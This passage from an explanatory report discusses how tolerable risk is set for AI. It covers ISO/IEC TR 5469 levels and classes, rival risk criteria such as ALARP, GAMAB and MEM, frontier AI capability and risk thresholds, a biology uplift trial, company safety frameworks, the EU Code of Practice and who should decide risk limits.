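| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool that generates code for the stop function |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decisions | A tool that suggests test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A network that plans the arm's path, and so affects how often the arm has to stop |
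| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | A network that counts finished parts in a sealed-off part of the computer |

The *technology class* describes how far existing methods can show that the AI has the properties it needs:

- **Class I:** developers can build and review the AI under existing functional safety standards. A simple formula whose values an engineer has set by hand would usually qualify.
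- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify extra requirements and tests that fill the gap.
- **Class III:** existing standards are not enough, and no known methods fill the gap.

One system can have components in different classes. The ordinary software libraries that run a neural network may be in Class I, while the network itself is more likely to be in Class II or III.

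At level D, existing standards are enough for every class because the AI cannot affect the safety function. At the other levels, they are enough for Class I, but Class II also needs extra requirements. ISO/IEC TR 5469 identified no adequate methods for Class III at the time of publication. Class III lacks such methods almost by definition, since a network is no longer in that class once someone finds a way to check it.

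*Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* describes networks that locate people near a robot and set its speed accordingly. The robot can then speed up when everyone is far away, whereas a conventional cell might always run at the speed needed for the worst case. If the robot relies on these networks to protect people, they are at level A1 in ISO/IEC TR 5469. Their class depends on the tests and other evidence the developers can produce.

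If those networks were in Class III, the integrator could keep a conventional scanner to stop the arm and use the networks only to slow it earlier. That would move them to level C, which includes AI that adds protection but whose failure is not critical. But the scheme has no adequate methods for Class III at level C either, so the integrator would have to isolate the networks well enough to reach level D. That is also the only level at which the scheme allows AI to keep learning while in use.

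Another option is a human supervisor, but supervision can create new risks. In an example from TR 5469, a driver doesn't know there is black ice on the road, cannot see why the autonomous car is driving so carefully, and takes over.

### ALARP and its rivals

Passing a set of tests doesn't show that the remaining risk is acceptable. TR 5469 therefore divides AI development into three stages: acquiring data, learning from it, and producing outputs. For each stage, developers define desirable properties, choose methods to achieve them, and set criteria for accepting the results, such as a limit on the network's estimated uncertainty. They then need an overall argument that these criteria fit general criteria for acceptable risk, "such as ALARP, MEM, GAMAB, or PRB".

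The drafters don't explain these criteria. ALARP is the British rule from the previous section. GAMAB comes from French railways and stands for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good". Under GAMAB, a new system must be at least as safe overall as comparable existing systems, though it may be worse in one respect if it is better in another. PRB, or positive risk balance, is a similar idea from automated driving, where the usual comparison is with human drivers.

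Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) starts from the death rate of the healthiest age group, children of about 5 to 15. The European railway standard EN 50126 put this rate at 2 in 10,000 a year. A new technical system may add at most a twentieth of it, because people are exposed to many such systems at once. The limit is therefore 1 in 100,000 a year for each person.

These criteria can give opposite results. Suppose a cell with a laser scanner has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance per year of killing its worker, and replacing the scanner with a neural network would raise this to 1 in 200,000. The new cell meets MEM but fails GAMAB. Now suppose the old cell's risk was 1 in 20,000 and the network lowers it to 1 in 50,000. The new cell meets GAMAB but fails MEM. Under ALARP, the result in both cases depends on what else the company could do. If keeping the scanner alongside the network costs little, the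 company has to keep it.

TR 5469 contains no rule for choosing between the criteria, so a developer could pick whichever one the system meets. The level of tolerable risk therefore remains about as open as it is in Guide 51.

### The successor to TR 5469

A successor to TR 5469, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation. It is a technical specification, so unlike TR 5469 it can contain requirements. According to BSI, the British standards body, a joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing it. Part 1 will contain the requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. The latest recorded step was the close of voting on a committee draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, on 11 April 2026.

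DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German project page for Part 1, lists what the requirements will cover: terminology, properties, risk factors, processes, methods, techniques and architectures. Developers are to use these requirements with existing functional safety standards. The scope is almost the same as that of TR 5469, but it includes AI tools for verifying safety functions as well as for designing and developing them. It is still limited to safety functions, so developers who want to use AI for inherently safe design would probably have to wait for another document.

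## How much risk from frontier AI is tolerable

A wrong judgement about tolerable risk in a robot cell might lead to one worker's death. *Frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models, might one day help someone kill thousands of people. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. The companies could choose what kind of threshold to use.

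### Two kinds of threshold

A *risk threshold* is a limit stated as a probability and severity of harm, like HSE's limits for individual and societal risk. A *capability threshold* is a limit stated as something a model can do, such as guiding a beginner through making a dangerous virus. A model that reaches a capability threshold needs stronger safeguards.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, proposed using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. A company would first decide how much risk is too much. It would then build a risk model, which traces the steps from a capability to harm, and work out which capability would push the risk over the limit. The company would rely mainly on that capability threshold when deciding whether to release a model.

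Companies use capability thresholds because capabilities are easier to measure than risk. A company can test whether a model gives correct advice on growing cells, but it can't easily find out whether a terrorist group exists that will use the model and succeed. However, capability thresholds set without any risk threshold may allow far more risk from one source than another, such as from cyberattacks than from biological weapons, without anyone noticing. Setting a risk threshold in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

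However, the limit gives the company a reason to underestimate risk. Because risk estimates are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues wanted thresholds to inform decisions for now, but not determine them.

Companies have mostly adopted the second half of this proposal but not the first. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), their safety frameworks typically don't set explicit quantitative risk thresholds like those used in aviation or nuclear power.

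In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how much harm AI adds. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm from a success, then compare the result with and without AI. Their illustrative model for cyberattacks starts from an uncertain estimate of worldwide harm from cybercrime, $500 billion a year with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. For biological attacks, they found the evidence too thin to support a numerical estimate.

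### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that society will tolerate a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a model's help leads to an attack killing 1,000 people, and that five groups attempt such an attack each year. With probabilities this small, the yearly risk from the model is about five times what it adds to each group's chance of success. The most it may add is therefore

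(1/10,000) ÷ 5 = 1/50,000 = 0.002 percentage points.

A group with a 0.1% chance of success without the model could have at most a 0.102% chance with it.

The limit itself is plausible. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of industrial limits in which Britain's Health and Safety Commission treated a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable for accidents killing 1,000 people during the transport of dangerous substances. If anything, this limit is lenient, since the Swiss equivalent for fixed installations and tunnels is 1 in a billion, which would make the allowance 100,000 times smaller.

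The result also depends on things the company is unlikely to know. If the model's reputation persuades a sixth group to try, and that group has a 0.1% chance of success, the yearly risk rises by 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the limit, even if the model gives no useful help. Governments may have intelligence on how many such groups exist, but companies generally don't.

A risk limit also needs to specify whether it applies to each company or to all of them together. If ten companies each use up the 1 in 10,000 limit, the total risk is 1 in 1,000. US regulators accounted for this kind of addition in their limits for rocket launches. They used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers (debris, toxic release and blast), and when they merged the three, they set the combined limit at 100 in a million.

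### What a trial can detect

The best public evidence on how much AI helps beginners in a biology laboratory comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions to attempt tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

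Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). The difference isn't statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the models were useless. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of AI ranges from cutting the success rate to about a quarter to multiplying it by 2.6. Multiplying a 6.6% success rate by 2.6 would raise it by nearly 11 percentage points, more than 5,000 times the allowance in the example.

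The trial had little statistical power because so few people succeeded. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, Hong and colleagues would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect, and a 73% chance if it had tripled the odds. A bigger trial would not solve the problem. Under the standard formula, detecting a difference of 0.002 percentage points from the same 6.6% base rate, with the usual 80% power, would take about 2.4 billion people in each group.

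There were signs of a smaller benefit. The share of people who reached a step was higher with AI for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. A pooled analysis suggested that AI multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues call this modest. If the same multiplier applied to a group with a 0.1% chance of carrying out an attack, it would add 0.04 percentage points, which is 20 times the allowance.

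The trial's result may well not apply to a real attack, because a real attacker would also have to acquire materials, set up a laboratory and combine the steps into one project. The models also date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. A trial like this can help a company judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, but it cannot show that the risk is below 1 in 10,000. Any company that claims the risk is that low is relying mostly on its risk model.

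### What the companies have written down

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Scores were among the lowest for stating a risk tolerance, which is the maximum risk a company will accept.

| Company | Harm named in the framework | Score for setting a risk tolerance |
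|---|---|---|
| Meta | A list of catastrophic outcomes, including widespread economic damage from scams | 22% |
| OpenAI | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | 16% |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion of damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism | 13% |
| The other nine | Mostly vaguer, such as Google DeepMind's "heightened risk of severe harm" | Below 10% |

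None of the twelve gives a probability for the harm it describes. Guide 51 defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and they have stated only the severity. OpenAI's framework classes thousands of deaths as severe harm, but does not state whether OpenAI would accept a 1 in 100 or a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of them.

These scores cover written commitments, so a company with good practices but a thin document scores badly. The scoring also involves judgement, and the assessors' organisation, SaferAI, helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. More fundamentally, the criteria come from a proposal by Campos and colleagues (2025) that draws on aviation and nuclear power, and a company that thinks those industries are a poor model for AI would not accept them. It would still struggle to explain why no company does well even by the industry's own standards.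 A framework combining the best existing answer to every criterion would score 54%.

Anthropic published a new version of its policy in February 2026, too late for the assessment to cover it. The old version acknowledged that AI able to enhance or automate sophisticated cyberattacks could pose serious risks, but left the capability threshold undecided. According to Anterola and colleagues, the new version dropped this category without settling the threshold, so although Anthropic still tests for these abilities, its policy has no threshold for them that would trigger safeguards.

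OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have cyber thresholds, but of different kinds. One of OpenAI's is the capability to automate attacks from start to finish against "reasonably hardened targets". Google DeepMind's refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", which is closer to a risk threshold but has no figure for "severe". A model could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

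### Compared with what?

The worked example limits *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds relative to a chosen baseline. This makes sense where the danger existed before AI. For example, withholding a model doesn't protect anyone if the same instructions are available in a library. Koessler and colleagues generally prefer marginal risk in such cases, but want the increase stated in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

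The choice of baseline is a problem because different baselines can give very different answers. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a review that draws on Guide 51, found developers comparing their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models and their competitors' models. Suppose that each new model adds 0.002 percentage points to a group's chance of success compared with the best model already available. Each release passes its developer's test, but after ten releases the group's chance has risen by 0.02 points, ten times the allowance.

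Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) makes a similar criticism of most company frameworks, which compare new models with existing AI and so may treat growing danger as normal. The French GAMAB rule also uses existing systems as its baseline, but it allows no overall increase in risk, so risk cannot build up from one system to the next.

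Some frameworks go further and let a company loosen its standards in response to a competitor's behaviour. Under the Anthropic policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed, if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. That reasoning is correct for one company in isolation, but if every company adopts it, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. Measuring that contribution against a baseline fixed at a date before such models existed would avoid this, though the baseline would get harder to estimate every year.

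### What the EU Code requires

The EU's general-purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, though not the only one. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission will begin enforcing the underlying rules on 2 August 2026.

Commitment 4 of the Code, published in full on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers *systemic risk*, which roughly means the large-scale risks of the most capable models. A company that signs must specify its criteria for accepting these risks, determine whether its model's risks are acceptable, and decide on that basis whether to proceed with developing, selling or using the model.

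The company must also leave a safety margin. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the margin has to allow for models improving after the assessment, tests that miss some of what a model can do, and users getting around the safeguards. With a capability threshold, the company could add safeguards once a model can guide a beginner through most of the steps to making a virus, rather than all of them. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often leave out such margins.

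The Code doesn't set an acceptable level of risk or require companies to estimate risk as a number; a word such as "moderate" is enough. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining the term, and that experts do not agree on what the state of the art is. The Code therefore gets companies to set a limit on risk and explain it, which is more than most had done, but lets them choose the limit.

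### Borrowing limits from aviation and nuclear power

Supporters of explicit limits often point to aviation. In the US, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Campos and colleagues want AI companies to state their tolerance in the same form, as a probability and a severity, and to derive their capability thresholds and safeguards from it. Their best argument is that a company without a stated limit still implicitly accepts some level of risk through the safeguards it chooses, and outsiders can't easily challenge that level or notice when it rises.

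Ziosi and colleagues report that Raman and colleagues (2025) would extend thresholds to harms such as discrimination and deception. These harms are harder to fit into Guide 51's scheme because it is unclear what would count as one unit of harm, let alone how many units are tolerable.

The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of expert discussions at the AI Action Summit, gives the case for caution under the heading "Beware the analogy". Frontier models are new and keep changing, there are few past incidents to learn from, and people use them for almost anything. Some participants replied that nuclear power was also new when people started discussing thresholds for it.

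The British limits on reactor risk came after decades of reactor operation, but American engineers had already estimated the chance of a severe reactor accident in 1975, mostly by breaking it down into smaller failures and combining their probabilities. They could do this because a reactor has a known set of parts and one main job. Jackson and colleagues argue that frontier AI is different because nobody can list in advance the ways in which a general-purpose model might cause harm. Guide 51 would also ask for a list of the model's foreseeable misuses, which is just as hard to produce, though it would be quick for a simple product such as a paper shredder.

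Novelty is a weaker objection than open-ended use because novelty fades as incidents and data accumulate. Open-ended use persists, so a total risk figure for a model would always leave something out. This is less of a problem for limits on particular scenarios, such as the attack in the worked example, where the steps are at least known.

Borrowing another industry's risk limit raises a different problem from borrowing its method for setting one. Most regulators appear to have taken their limits from other industries, and maritime regulators even borrowed aviation's ratio of risk to benefit, using company revenue to measure the benefit. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because revenue leaves out benefits such as scientific discoveries. AI might deserve a looser limit than aviation if it cures diseases, or a stricter one because its accidents could be much larger,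 and the aviation figure doesn't help decide between them.

### When the harm could be total

Calculating risk as probability times severity does not work when the possible harm is human extinction. If extinction counts as infinitely bad, any chance of it is an infinite risk, and no frontier model could be tolerable. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, suggest that ALARP eases this problem because it could let a company deploy a model despite some remaining risk.

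This doesn't work if the harm is infinite. Any measure that reduced the risk at all would have an infinite benefit, so no cost could be disproportionate to it, and ALARP would require the company to take every possible precaution, including not building the model.

ALARP works better if the harm is finite but enormous. Suppose that extinction counts as 8 billion deaths, each valued at £1 million, the figure HSE used in 2001. A safeguard that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million is then worth £8 billion, and with the factor of ten suggested for high risks to the public, the company would have to spend up to £80 billion on it. It is questionable to apply a figure meant for small individual risks to the death of everyone at once, and the calculation ignores future generations. Even so, ALARP applied this way would not let a company deploy freely.

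HSE's approach is also stricter than Feakins and colleagues suggest. HSE has held that some consequences are too extreme to accept, however unlikely. A regulator who put extinction in that category would reject any risk of it without weighing costs.

ALARP has a more modest use here, which is to make a company list the further precautions it could take and justify each one it skips. This is possible even when nobody can estimate the total risk. One possible precaution is filtering dangerous biology out of the training data, which Ziosi and colleagues liken to inherently safe design. If filtering works and costs little, a company should do it whether the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000,000.

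### Who decides

Guide 51 bases tolerable risk on the current values of society. The Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents in US aviation, whereas frontier AI companies mostly set their own risk thresholds. Stelling and colleagues found almost no sign that any of the twelve companies they studied had sought outside guidance or public input on how much risk to accept.

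Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate body to set risk thresholds. A company earns money from releasing a model, while most of the people the model might harm have no say in its release. Participants in the OECD discussions also thought governments and the public should be involved, and they warned that a precise probability can hide the value judgement behind it.

Legislators have started to define the harm. According to Anterola and colleagues, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require companies to mitigate risks that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Britain's Canvey Island limit covers accidents of a similar size but, unlike the American definitions, also sets a frequency.

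SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. This gives the frameworks some legal force, but it also gives companies a reason to keep them vague, because it is harder to prove that a company broke a promise to avoid "severe" risk than a promise to keep risk below 1 in 10,000. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum that outsiders could audit, while letting companies set stricter limits.

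A regulator could share the work with others. In the worked example, elected politicians could choose the limit of 1 in 10,000, as British ministers in effect did for Canvey Island. Intelligence agencies could estimate the number of groups, and companies and independent testers could measure how much the model helps. Only the limit can be set without technical knowledge of AI, and none of the twelve frameworks includes one.
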